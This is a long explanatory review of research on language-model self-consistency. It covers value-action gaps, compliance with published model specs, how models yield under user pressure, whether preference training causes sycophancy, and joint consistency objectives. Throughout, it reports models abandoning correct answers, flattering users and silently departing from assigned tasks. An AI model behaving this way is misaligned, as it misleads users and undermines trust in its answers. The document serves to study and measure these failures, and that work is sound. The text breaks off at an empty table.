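In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) matched statements to behaviour more closely. They took 56 values from a well-known psychological theory, such as equality, loyalty and social power, and tested each in 132 settings made by combining 12 countries with 11 topics. In each setting, such as work in India, a model first rated how far it agreed with the value. In a separate query, it chose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. They averaged the answers over eight wordings of each question, so a mismatch is unlikely to come from one odd phrasing.

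The test covered 7,392 pairs of a value and a setting for each model. The table shows how often each model chose an action that went against its stated view.

| Model | Accepted the value, rejected the action | Rejected the value, chose the action | Share of pairs mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 626 | 427 | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 802 | 284 | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 903 | 203 | 15.0% |
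| GPT-4o mini | 415 | 729 | 15.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 497 | 695 | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B distilled version) | 789 | 413 | 16.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36 | 1,385 | 19.2% |

The models contradicted themselves a similar number of times, but in different ways. Claude usually endorsed a value and then chose against it. GPT-3.5 almost always rejected a value and then chose in line with it, perhaps because it tended to pick whichever action sounded more positive.

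The paper's main measure, an F1 score from 0 to 1, makes the gap look bigger because it ignores every pair where the model accepted both the value and the action. Suppose that out of 100 pairs a model accepts both in 80, rejects both in 5 and is mismatched in 15. Its answers match 85% of the time, but its F1 score is 10/(10 + 15), or 0.4. In the paper, GPT-4o mini had the highest average score, 0.56, while GPT-3.5 averaged 0.18. Shen and colleagues point out that random answers would score about 0.3 on data like theirs, where most answers are acceptances.

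If a model rejected a fifth of the values and, independently, a fifth of the actions, 32% of its pairs would be mismatched. A mismatch rate of 15% is less than half that, so the stated values do help predict the choices, though less than a user might expect. Results also varied by country. Llama's score was 0.51 for the United States and 0.30 for Uganda. For the Philippines, but not the United States, GPT-4o mini's choices departed sharply from what it said about choosing one's own goals.

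Some of the mismatches may come from the dataset. GPT-4o mini and the other models chose among actions that a language model had written, and human annotators judged 88% of a sample of 90 to be correct. If an action doesn't express the value it was written to express, it can produce a mismatch even when the model has been consistent. The models also selected these actions as multiple-choice answers rather than carrying them out.

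Neither the questionnaire study nor the study of values includes a model from 2026, so their figures may not hold for current models.

### The rules that developers publish

Developers also write rules for their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Because these are the developer's statements, a model that breaks a rule doesn't necessarily contradict itself. But users may reasonably take them as a description of how the model will behave, and the rules are far more specific than a personality questionnaire.

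*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow these documents. The researchers split OpenAI's into 46 statements and Anthropic's into 49, and took 23 more from the rules for Sparrow, a Google research chatbot described in 2022. GPT-4.1 wrote test prompts for each statement, and the researchers kept 20 of them, or 2,360 in all. Another language model then checked each answer against the rule and marked it as compliant or not.

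For the main result, the judge was a model from the same developer, so Claude's answers, for example, were judged by Claude against Anthropic's rules. Ahmed and colleagues treat this as a minimum standard, because a developer would have little reason to object that its own model misunderstood the rules. This test also extends the generator-evaluator gap, since the model's answers have to be consistent with both its own judgement and a written document. Anthropic's model complied 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. Averaging over judges from all three developers gave similar scores, so a developer's judge doesn't seem to have been especially lenient towards its own model.

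Compliance in ordinary use could be much higher than these figures, because the researchers chose prompts that would draw both compliant and non-compliant answers. When choosing them, they used GPT-4.1 both to answer the prompts and to judge the answers. Google's low score is also hard to interpret, because the Sparrow rules predate the Gemini models that were tested against them.

OpenAI has since run a similar test on newer models. For *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) wrote 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the Model Spec, each with a note on what would count as compliance. GPT-5 Thinking scored every answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant.

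| Model | Compliant answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The older models were trained before some of the current rules existed, so part of the improvement is expected. The most compliant model was also the judge, and judge models can grade their own mistakes too leniently, as in the test on medical images, although the notes on compliance should limit this. OpenAI warns against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because it didn't weight the prompts by importance or by how often such requests occur. The prompts are also simple everyday requests without tricks, which means that even the newest models break a rule in roughly one in eight fairly easy cases.

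Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should report how closely their models follow their specifications. Ideally, an outside party would check these reports, since in this case OpenAI created the rules, the test and the judge.

### When the user simply disagrees

All these tests compare answers from separate queries or check one answer against a document. Users can also argue with the model within a session, and training on their approval may have encouraged it to back down.

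*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called SYCON-Bench. One part tests how models respond to disagreement without argument. The researchers told a model to defend one side of a debate question. After each of its first four replies, the user sent the same message, which began "I do not agree with your argument" and gave no reason. The score is roughly the number of replies, out of five, before the model first abandoned its side.

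OpenAI's o3-mini scored 4.97, GPT-4o 4.67 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 4.47, so these models rarely abandoned their assigned side. Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.44. Qwen2.5 7B scored only 0.83, which means it often failed to argue its assigned side even once. When it did start on that side, it stayed there in only 14.5% of its second replies, compared with 45% for Llama 3.1 8B and 100% for Qwen2.5 72B.

When the researchers told Qwen2.5 7B to answer as a person called Andrew, its score rose sharply, to 4.02. The model could evidently hold a position, but whether it did depended on how the prompt described its role.

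The debate test is limited because the researchers gave the model its position. A model that abandons it has disobeyed an instruction but may not have changed any view of its own. Another part of SYCON-Bench is closer to ordinary use. The user's question contains a false assumption, and if the model corrects it, the user expresses doubt, repeats the claim more confidently and offers anecdotes to support it. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored 2.92 on this part, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 3.21. But a model that misses the false assumption from the start also gets a low score, so these scores don't separate reversals from ignorance.

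### Reversals that help and reversals that harm

Factual questions, unlike debates, have right answers, so a model that changes its answer may be correcting a mistake or making a new one. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro questions about mathematics and medicine, then objected to the answers with increasingly forceful rebuttals. They call a change from wrong to right "progressive" sycophancy and a change from right to wrong "regressive" sycophancy. They found sycophancy in 58% of cases overall, counting both kinds.

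A count of changed answers is of little use unless it separates changes to right answers from changes to wrong ones. In an invented example, two models each answer 100 yes-or-no questions and get 60 right, and a user objects to every answer without giving a reason. The first model changes half its answers regardless of whether they are right, so it loses 30 correct answers, gains 20, and ends with 50. The second changes 10 of its correct answers and all 40 of its wrong ones, and ends with 90. Both changed 50 answers, but the first gave in to the user, while the second seems to have sensibly taken the objection as a reason to check its work.

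*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) counts only changes from right to wrong, which avoids treating a correction as a fault. It calls a change from wrong to right "not clearly an error". But this count leaves out whether the model rechecked its answer or merely yielded, which matters for self-consistency. In the example, the first model's 20 corrections were luck, because it would have dropped those answers whether or not they were wrong. Comparing how often a model drops right answers with how often it drops wrong ones would show which it had done.

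Fanous and colleagues also found that simple rebuttals produced the most changes from wrong to right, while rebuttals with citations produced the most from right to wrong. A citation against a correct answer must be false or misapplied, but it looks like evidence. A model that changes its answer in response may be giving citations too much weight, which is a different weakness from favoring agreement with the user. Changes in both directions tended to last, persisting 78.5% of the time.

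These figures depend partly on how the researchers wrote the prompts. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, found that models gave way at different rates depending on where the prompt placed an instruction about the answer's format. It also found that most of a reported difference between objecting before and after the model answers came from whether the objection named a particular answer. The models in the audit still gave way to objections of every strength, so the behaviour is real even if the exact rates aren't reliable. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of relationship advice, cites Kim and Khashabi's similar finding that models give way more when an exchange looks like conversational feedback than like an evaluation task.

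### Do current models still give way?

Language models do contradict themselves, at least in conversations designed to make them do so. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another language model played the user and wrote five messages, adapting each one to the previous reply. *SPINE* (2026) also uses adaptive objections, in conversations of up to 25 turns.

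Pulipaka and colleagues distinguish yielding to pressure from responding to evidence, which is a separate issue from whether an answer is right or wrong. In their running example, the user is a team leader who suspects a colleague of missing a deadline on purpose, and the model replies that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent. The model should keep that position if the user answers "I need you to take my side", but change it if the user produces a verified message in which the colleague admits to doing it on purpose.

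On average, the models changed position under pressure alone in 33% of the conversations, ranging from 14% to 46%. The judge never found a model refusing to change its position when the evidence called for it. Of all the failures the judge cited, of any kind, 94% came after the first reply.

As with SpecEval, these figures don't show how often the problem occurs in everyday use. The researchers revised the scenarios repeatedly so that a careful reply wouldn't remove the pressure. They also wrote two versions of each and, where possible, kept one on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had failed. The judge was another language model, whose scores agreed with human labels reasonably well but far from perfectly.

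Instructions helped a lot. When a prompt told the models to put accuracy first, they gave way to pressure in only 5% of conversations, but many also became cold. Gemini 3.8 Flash's overall rate of sycophantic failures fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, while in a separate set of conversations, the rate at which it ignored or misrepresented users' feelings rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth lowered the sycophancy rate to 24.9% and avoided the coldness. The researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

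None of these tests reproduces the savings conversation, in which the model states a general rule and, several turns later, meets a case that the rule covers. SYCON-Bench gives the model its position, and SycEval and FIGS mainly test whether pressure changes its judgement on the same question. One FIGS rule comes close. It covers a model that admits the colleague's intent is unproven but still drafts a demand for dismissal. However, the judge compares the draft with the evidence, not with what the model said earlier. A direct test would need no pressure. It would prompt the model for a rule, turn to other topics, and then raise a case that the rule covers without mentioning the rule.

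### Contradiction or exception?

Such a test would still need a way to tell a broken rule from a reasonable exception. For example, OpenAI's rule on imminent harm requires the assistant to acknowledge its lack of expertise and give generic safety advice. When someone needed CPR, several models explained how to perform it, and the judges in SpecEval marked them non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording of the rule. The rule was meant to prevent harm, and telling a bystander how to do CPR does that better than a disclaimer.

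Similarly, in the study of values, a model endorsed loyalty in the context of religion in the United States, then chose to criticise members of its religious group when it disagreed with them, instead of supporting them "in every instance". Shen and colleagues count this as a mismatch and list it among their examples of potential risk. But few people would define loyalty as never criticising your friends. One of the researchers sorted 7,106 mismatches by the harm they might point to, and only 480 fell into a category of harm. This doesn't show how many of the others were reasonable exceptions, because a contradiction can also be harmless.

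Other rules allow no exceptions. In one of OpenAI's test prompts, the developer instructs the model to reply with a single haiku "no matter what", and the user asks for three to choose from. Three haiku would probably suit the user better, but writing them would clearly break the rule. By contrast, OpenAI says refusals should "typically" be one sentence long, so it would take a pattern of long refusals, not just one, to break that rule.

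Most rules fall somewhere in between, and then it helps to ask what changed between the rule and the case. In the savings conversation, the reason for the rule against shares was the risk of losing money the user needed. A promise from the user's parents to cover any loss on the deposit would justify an exception, but a friend's profit on chip makers' shares doesn't, because it has no bearing on that risk.

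Researchers could test this by changing one detail at a time. If the advice changes when the parents' promise is added, but not when the user merely sounds keener on shares, the model is making an exception because of the promise. It should also make that exception for other users with the same promise, including one who hopes to hear that shares are too risky. A model that makes exceptions only when the user wants one is deferring to the user, even if its explanation sounds good.

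If a model's stated rule includes the word "never" but the model makes exceptions for good reasons, its advice may be sound, but its description of itself is still wrong. A narrower rule would have been more useful to a user who relied on the word "never".

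## Is preference training the cause, or would the contradictions appear anyway?

The chatbot that broke its own rule about savings had been through preference training. Almost every chatbot has, so the failure alone is weak evidence that this training caused it. Three explanations are plausible.

Preference training may cause the contradictions, because the reward favours agreement and fluency. If so, a model should contradict itself little before preference training and more afterwards, and the size of the increase should depend on what the reward favours. Text prediction may cause them instead. A model trained on text by many authors who disagree could learn one habit for questions about principles and another for replying to a worried friend, without connecting the two. The contradictions should then appear before preference training, and changing the reward should make little difference.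 Or the model may lack the ability to connect the two answers, in which case larger models and models trained to reason at length should do better.

All three can be partly true. A model might learn from its training text to echo whoever is speaking, and a reward for agreement might then strengthen the habit.

### The same model before and after

Testing the first explanation requires copies of one model from each stage of training, which few developers release. *Don't Blame The Preferences* compares three small open models for which such copies exist: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, with 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters. Each learned first from written examples and then from preferences, by a method that needs no separate reward model. The best-known version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), takes pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected, and treats

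β · log( q(y | x) / p(y | x) )

as the reward of answer y. This is the quantity that the KL penalty subtracts in ordinary RLHF. Training raises it for the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

The table shows sycophancy scores in percent. The first test measures how often a model drops a correct answer when the user objects. The second measures how often it agrees with the user's stated opinion, with 50% being neutral. The third averages several signs of undue support in personal advice, such as leaving a doubtful premise unchallenged.

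| Test | Model | Text prediction only | After written examples | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops right answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agrees with opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
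| Undue support | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, and the average change over all nine was only 0.3 points. Much bigger changes came earlier. By the end of training on written examples, undue support had risen by 27 to 35 points, and the share of right answers that the models dropped had fallen by 8 to 18 points. The written examples didn't cause all of these changes. Before training on them, SmolLM3 went through an intermediate stage on a smaller, better selection of data, after which it dropped only 24.5% of its right answers. The written examples then raised this to 53.4%.

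These scores are good evidence that preference training wasn't the main source of sycophancy in the three models, but they don't fully rule out the reward as a cause. Many of the written examples came from frontier models that had been through preference training themselves, so the small models could have picked up sycophancy that began with the reward used to train those models. The preference data also leaned toward sycophancy. In all three families, the chosen answers activated an internal pattern linked to sycophancy more strongly than the rejected ones did.

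### Preferences that no rater expressed

In a milder test, DPO had a much larger effect on OLMo 3. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in their study answered correctly, then objected in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" OLMo 3 dropped its right answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards, a rise of 20 points, compared with 3.3 points in the table. The test in the table used rebuttals that escalated to arguments and citations, and OLMo 3 already gave in to most of them before DPO, so the milder objections may have left more room for an increase. For Tülu 3, both studies found that DPO slightly reduced the rate.

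The jump in OLMo 3 doesn't show that raters taught it to agree. For nearly half of the preference pairs, nobody judged the answers. The developers had Qwen3-32B write the chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B write the rejected one, assuming the larger model's answer would be better. GPT-4.1 judged most of the rest.

Qwen3-32B gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and OLMo 3 seems to have learned this difference along with the difference in quality. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 only on pairs in which the 32B model's answer was chosen over the 0.6B model's, it dropped 35% of its right answers. When they swapped the labels, it dropped 0.6%.

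They repeated this with 15 pairs of models, one writing the chosen answers and the other the rejected ones. If the first gives in at rate s₁ and the second at rate s₂, the trained model's rate should rise with ln(s₁/s₂), because the DPO reward is also the logarithm of a ratio. For the two Qwen models, this is ln 22.5, or about 3.1. The measure accounted for 76% of the variation in how often the trained models gave in.

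Almost none of the training pairs showed a model giving in. Only 4% were multi-turn conversations, and an AI judge found agreement with the user in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When just one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, it was the chosen answer only 10.6% of the time. The amplification that Shapira and colleagues describe depends on data that favours agreement, so it doesn't explain this result. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs didn't help, which suggests the signal is spread thinly across the dataset.

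Six other methods that compare chosen with rejected answers had at least as large an effect as DPO. Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answers had less than half the effect. Preference training can therefore make a model abandon correct answers even when no rater has rewarded agreement.

Confident mistakes also start to increase before preference training. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that they rose from 0.28% to 1.16% of Tülu 3's answers after training on written examples. The paper describes such mistakes as a failure of reward optimisation and attributes their further growth to DPO and verifiable rewards, but this fourfold rise happened before both of those stages.

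Hardly anyone has directly measured self-consistency before and after preference training. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) comes fairly close by measuring how far trained models silently depart from their assigned task. In a controlled run, training on written examples produced a gap of 8.7 percentage points, and DPO added another 11.5. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), by contrast, DPO improved the match between a model's decisions and its explanations, because the researchers had ranked the training pairs by that match. DPO can evidently increase or reduce consistency, depending on what the training pairs favour.

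### Are base models already sycophantic?

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether base models, which have only learned to predict text, are sycophantic, as Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large base models already agreed with opinions that a user stated, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in Google's larger PaLM base models, and more of it after instruction tuning. But the same year, a writer known as nostalgebraist reran one of the 2022 tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

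A base model is trained to predict what comes next, so it can agree with a user without any tendency to please them. If the text so far describes a committed conservative, a conservative answer is a likely continuation.

Yao and colleagues think the two camps measured different behaviours. They tested 13 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from five model families on multiple-choice questions. In one set-up, the prompt included a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before the model answered. Every base model shifted towards the claimed answer, and a professor's claim shifted it further than an unreliable stranger's. Much of this shift came from simply mentioning a letter. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of the professor's claim.

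In the other set-up, the user objected to the model's answer without giving a reason or another answer. The three base models that the researchers could test this way mostly kept their correct answers, but every checkpoint with further training dropped correct answers more often than its base model did. This rate had already risen after training on written examples. DPO then lowered it in Tülu 3 and raised it in OLMo 2.

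Counting changed answers can also hide how much a user influences a model. Yao and colleagues measure how firmly a model holds its answer by its lead,

log( probability of its own answer / probability of the suggested answer )

The user's claim reduces the lead by an amount they call the push. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a base model gives 50% to the right answer and 25% to a wrong one, so its lead is ln 2, or 0.69. After further training, it gives them 90% and 3%, and the lead is ln 30, or 3.4. A push of 1 is enough to change the base model's answer, but a push of 3 doesn't change the trained model's, even though the user has influenced it three times as much. In the real models, further training made the typical lead two to twenty times as large, so a trained model can look more resistant than its base model without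 giving the user's claim any less weight.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints of 30 models. They supplied the model's first verdict, for example on someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The user then stated the opposite opinion or made a neutral remark. The score is how much more often the model dropped its verdict after the opinion than after the remark. Most models already gave way to the user's opinion before they were trained on the written examples. Between the base model and the released one, the score typically changed by 11 percentage points, rising in some models and falling in others.

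After developers added instructions and answers to the text OLMo 3 was learning to predict, the score rose from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 training steps. Recent base models have therefore often been trained on the kind of text used for chatbots, so they are poor evidence of what text prediction does by itself.

Later training more clearly affected which questions a model gave way on. Hermes 3 and Meta's Instruct model were both trained from the same Llama 3.1 base model. In the peanut case, the user's opinion raised Hermes 3's chance of dropping its verdict from 12% to 94%, but Meta's only from 49% to 60%. If the released models' habits came entirely from the base model, they should have given way on much the same questions.

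### Facts learned in one direction

The best evidence that text prediction can leave related facts unconnected comes from Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023). In *The Reversal Curse*, they found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", a failure that has nothing to do with pleasing users. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes their test, which used invented celebrities so that the facts couldn't have appeared in the models' earlier training data. Some celebrities always appeared with the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others always with the description first.

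The training sum helps explain the failure because it contains a term for predicting the film after the name, but none for predicting the name after the film. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) also attributes the problem partly to the training objective. Pres and colleagues list the problem among the self-consistency failures that remain after training on single answers.

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, the pattern in which a few things are mentioned very often and most things rarely, so many facts may appear in only one direction. They trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once in reverse, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. This greatly improved performance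 on reversed questions. Because changing the data helped so much, the curse is probably not a fixed limit on what such models can learn, and no reward was involved in causing or reducing it.

A model with this gap can avoid contradicting itself by answering "I don't know" when asked who directed the film. It contradicts itself when it names somebody else, which a reward for confident answers would encourage.

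### Larger models and reasoning models

If models contradicted themselves mainly because they lacked ability, larger ones should do it less. Blank and colleagues found that larger models often gave in more, as with the two Qwen models, and Shapira and colleagues also say sycophancy tends to increase with size. But Huang and Cai's results on factual claims suggest the opposite. The table shows their score in percentage points for the base model, then the released one.

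| Released model | Smaller version (7 or 8 billion parameters) | Larger version (32 or 70 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 Instruct | 26 → 49 | 25 → 29 |
| OLMo 3 Think | 26 → 56 | 25 → 25 |
| Tülu 3 | 13 → 23 | 23 → 15 |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct | 13 → 37 | 23 → 11 |
| Hermes 3 | 13 → 31 | 23 → 26 |

All the larger released models gave way less than their smaller versions, but this wasn't true of the base models. The difference arose in later training, which made every small model give way more and had mixed effects on the large ones.

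Part of the difference may come from how much the models know. Half of the first answers that Huang and Cai supplied were false. A model that knows better will often drop a false answer after a neutral remark, so adding the user's opinion changes fewer answers. Blank and colleagues counted only correct answers that the model itself had given. Yao and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that size had a small effect on how much the user's opinion swayed them.

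Reasoning helps when the contradiction comes from a calculation. In Lin and colleagues' ordering tests, o4-mini easily beat GPT-4o on the fictional map, but not on the birth dates of obscure historical figures, since reasoning can't supply a date that the model never learned properly.

It is less clear how training on verifiable rewards affects a model's tendency to give way to users. *Don't Blame The Preferences* found that this stage raised OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions from 81.8% to 93.5%, a bigger rise than DPO had caused. But Blank and colleagues found no change in how often the same model dropped right answers. OLMo 3 Think was trained to reason before it answers, but Huang and Cai gave it an empty reasoning section, so its score doesn't show whether reasoning would have helped.

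A model can also fail to use information it has. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested whether models could recall information from earlier in the prompt. OLMo 2 failed 194 times in 400 as a base model, 58 times after training on written examples, 49 times after DPO and 48 times after training on verifiable rewards. But when developers trained an OLMo 3 base model directly on rewards for code, its recall fell from 59% to 51%. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, showed no clear decline in the information available there. The model may have kept the information but used it less.

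Lack of ability is therefore a good explanation for contradictions about maps and family trees, but a poor one for why models give in to users. Some of the most capable models available are among the eight recent ones that changed position under pressure alone in a third of conversations.

### One base model, several rewards

Huang and Cai point out that the data, objective and length of training all change at once between training stages. Comparing stages can therefore show when a behavior appeared, but not which change caused it. "Consistency" also refers to different measurements. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026), training on verifiable rewards raised consistency, but there the term meant that different models reached the same answer from the same reasoning. A model could improve on that measure and still contradict itself.

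A better experiment would train several copies of one base model with the same prompts, algorithm and training time, changing only the reward. One copy could learn from users' quick approval, another from raters with time to check the facts, and a third from an automatic check. A copy trained on random labels would show what the procedure does when the reward carries no information. If the copies first needed written examples to learn to answer questions, people should write them, so that the copies don't pick up another model's preferences.

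Every copy and the base model would then take the same consistency test. The test would include related questions in separate queries, with and without a hint of the user's opinion, and would repeat some questions word for word to measure how often answers conflict by chance. It would also include sessions that state a rule and later present a case that the rule covers. If the copy trained on quick approval contradicted itself much more than the others, the reward would be the cause. If every copy contradicted itself on the same questions as the base model, text prediction would be the likelier cause. Repeating the experiment with a larger base model would test the role of ability.

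Nobody seems to have fully tested whether preference training causes the contradictions. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* calls for future work to compare checkpoints trained with different algorithms on identical data. Blank and colleagues came closest by starting from one checkpoint, keeping the prompts fixed and changing only who wrote the chosen and rejected answers. This moved the rate of dropped answers from 0.6% to 35%, which is strong evidence that preference data can cause the behaviour. However, they didn't compare human approval with other rewards, and they tested objections within a session, not contradictions between separate answers.

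Huang and Cai could compare several rewards because OLMo 3's developers had trained five copies of the 7-billion-parameter base model by reinforcement learning alone, without written examples. For the copies trained on mathematics and code, using the base model's behaviour to predict which questions they would give way on removed over 90% of the error that remained after accounting for answers given without pressure. The figure was only 33% for a copy trained on a different reward, labelled "IF". All these figures fell when Huang and Cai used the models' own chat format instead of plain speaker labels. The comparison suggests that some rewards leave a base model's habits mostly intact while others change them more, but none of the five copies learned from users' approval alone, and the test again measured yielding to a user.

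## Can a reward compare a model's answers with one another?

A reward that scores one answer at a time doesn't compare a model's answers to different prompts, so Pres and colleagues propose scoring answers together. They don't test the proposal, but they point out that several existing training methods already do something similar for particular kinds of consistency.

### The joint objective

Training would take two related prompts, x₁ and x₂, and have the model answer each in a separate query. A consistency function, φ, would then score the two answers together. In the simplest version, φ is 0 if the answers fit and −1 if they conflict. The model trains to maximise

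(ordinary objective) + λ · E[ φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂) ]

The ordinary objective can be any of the sums used in standard training. E is again an average over the answers the model might give, and λ sets how much consistency counts. This λ is different from the one Shapira and colleagues used for their penalty on agreement. The formula extends to three or more answers, which would be needed to check the order of birth dates.

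Pres and colleagues build φ from two rules. The first determines which prompts are related, and the second determines how the answers to related prompts must fit together. For sycophancy, two prompts are related if they contain the same question but reveal different opinions, and the answers fit if they mean the same thing. If the prompts aren't related, φ is 0 whatever the answers are. The first rule matters in practice because a million prompts form about 500 billion pairs and hardly any could produce a contradiction, so developers have to find or write the ones that could.

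They also need a way to compute φ. A program can compare two multiple-choice answers, and a language model can judge longer ones. Developers could also train a reward model on people's judgements of whether answers fit. This may only move the difficulty from writing a good reward to writing a good φ, but Pres and colleagues argue that checking whether two answers fit is much easier than writing a consistent answer. Their argument is convincing for multiple-choice questions, but less so for two sympathetic replies to a couple about the same deception, which conflict in what they imply.

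### A penalty for the contradictory promise

In the earlier example about breaking a promise for convenience, the contradictory pair of answers, "no" and "you were right", had the highest total score. The joint objective subtracts λ from that pair's score and leaves the other pairs' scores unchanged.

| General question | The user's own case | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | You were right | 1.7 | 1.45 | 1.2 |
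| Sometimes | You were right | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| No | You were wrong | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Sometimes | You were wrong | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Once λ is above 0.2, the best pair is "sometimes" and "you were right". The model has become consistent by weakening its principle, and it still tells the user what they want to hear. Giving up "no" lowers the total score by 0.2, while giving up "you were right" lowers it by 0.3. The penalty therefore removes the contradiction through the change that loses the least score, which depends on the same scores that caused the problem.

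Developers who trust the principle can hold "no" fixed and train only the other answer. The choice is then between rewards of 1.7 − λ and 1.4, so the model tells the user "you were wrong" once λ is above 0.3. At λ = 0.25, it would still contradict itself. Pres and colleagues mention this kind of training, in which each update treats one answer as fixed. But they suggest alternating between the two answers, which would let the principle weaken again.

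The result of training can also depend on the model's starting answers. At λ = 0.5, a model that starts with "no" and "you were wrong" scores 1.4. Changing either answer alone lowers the total to 1.2, so training that changes one answer at a time would keep both, although "sometimes" and "you were right" would score more. Pres and colleagues compare this kind of training to a cooperative game in which each prompt has its own player, and such games can settle on an outcome that isn't the best.

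A φ that makes mistakes needs a larger λ. If it flags the contradictory pair 60% of the time and each of the other pairs 10% of the time, the contradictory pair loses only 0.5λ on average relative to the others. λ must then be above 0.4, instead of 0.2, to keep the contradictory pair from getting the highest reward.

### Ruling contradictions out, or filtering them

Instead of using a penalty, developers could impose a hard constraint, choosing the best model from only those that satisfy φ. Ordinary training can't easily enforce this, because it improves a model through many small adjustments, and a hard constraint doesn't reward a model for coming closer to satisfying φ. Pres and colleagues therefore suggest applying the constraint when the model answers, for example by sampling several answers and discarding those that conflict. To catch conflicts between answers given to two users in separate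 sessions, the system would have to store the first answer and recognise that the second question is related to it.

The remaining option is to train the model towards the consistent distribution of answers nearest to its current one. In the simplest version, developers sample pairs of answers, discard the contradictory pairs and fine-tune the model on the rest.

In the promise example, after ordinary training with β = 0.1, the model said "no" about 88% of the time and "you were right" about 95% of the time, and contradicted itself 84% of the time. Filtering out the contradictory pairs leaves 16%. Of these, about 71% are "sometimes" with "you were right" and 26% are "no" with "you were wrong". A model that fits these pairs perfectly will say "no" 26% of the time and "you were right" 71% of the time. But it still answers the two users independently, so it contradicts itself about 18% of the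 time (0.26 × 0.71). Another round of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning would reduce this to about 6%.

Filtering also weakens the principle, since "no" falls from 88% to 26% after one round and to 9% after two. Nobody chose that outcome, which arises because the nearest consistent distribution keeps whatever the model was already most likely to say, in this case "you were right".

### Ignoring a user's hint

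In the most thoroughly tested form of consistency training, the model gets the same question with and without an irrelevant cue, such as a hint of what the user believes. It is then trained to give the answer it gave without the cue even when the cue is present, so no answer key or rater is needed to decide which answer should change.

In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a now-obsolete OpenAI model. They had it answer multiple-choice questions, reasoning step by step in half the cases. They then added to each question a sentence in which the user suggested a randomly chosen option, and fine-tuned the model to give its original answer anyway. Some of the suggestions were correct, so that the model would learn to ignore them rather than oppose them. The training data combined about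 10,000 of these examples with 10,000 ordinary instructions and the model's own answers to them.

This procedure does not compute φ during training. The comparison between the two prompts is built into the data, and training uses only the answer to the prompt with the hint, much as in the version of the promise example that holds "no" fixed.

The researchers tested the model on different sets of questions, using the cue from its training and eight others. For most cues, the score is how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt pushed it toward that answer. For "Are you sure?", the score is how often the model dropped a right answer, and for option order, it is how often the model's choice changed when the options swapped places. A control model had the same amount of further training on its own answers, but without hints.

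| Cue | Before | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
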